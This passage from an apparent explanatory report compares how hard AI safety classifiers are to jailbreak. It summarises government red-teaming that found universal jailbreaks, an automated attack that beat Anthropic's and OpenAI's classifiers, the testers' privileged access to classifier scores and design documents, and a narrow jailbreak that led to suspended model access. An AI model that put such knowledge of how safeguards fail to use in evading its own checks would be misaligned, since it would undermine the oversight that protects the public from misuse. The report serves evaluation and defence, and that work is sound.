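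Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. It attributes this to a deliberately wide safety margin around the model's cyber capabilities. It also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. These statements don't include rates, so they can't be used to add Fable 5.1 to the four-system comparison.

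### What outside testers found

Government testers have been more successful than bounty participants. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The testers found universal jailbreaks in several versions of the classifiers they examined, which included those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One discovery led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness.

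Anthropic gave these testers advantages that few real attackers would have: unguarded models, documents about the system's design and known vulnerabilities, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. Their success shows what well-informed experts can do, but a bounty is a better test of motivated outsiders. Anthropic's account doesn't give hours or numbers of queries, so we can't calculate a discovery rate to compare with the others.

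UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the effort required has grown. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over a similar period.

Automation could reverse part of that gain, because a program can do searching that would otherwise take hours of human effort. UK AISI reports that it developed a fully automated attack that succeeded against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and an OpenAI input classifier. Since both failed, the result doesn't show which is more robust.

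A jailbreak can also cause alarm without being universal. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off both models for all customers. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government had described only a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report, thought the model had been doing ordinary defensive work. An attack that narrow would not raise the vulnerability discovery rate, which counts only attacks that get answers to more than five of eight questions.

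In a passage quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute also says that the large differences in how hard systems are to break are "usually driven by how much company effort and resource" has gone into the defences. Anthropic has put years of work and several paid red-teaming campaigns into its constitutional classifiers. If they take longer to break than another company's conventional filter, that investment could be the reason.
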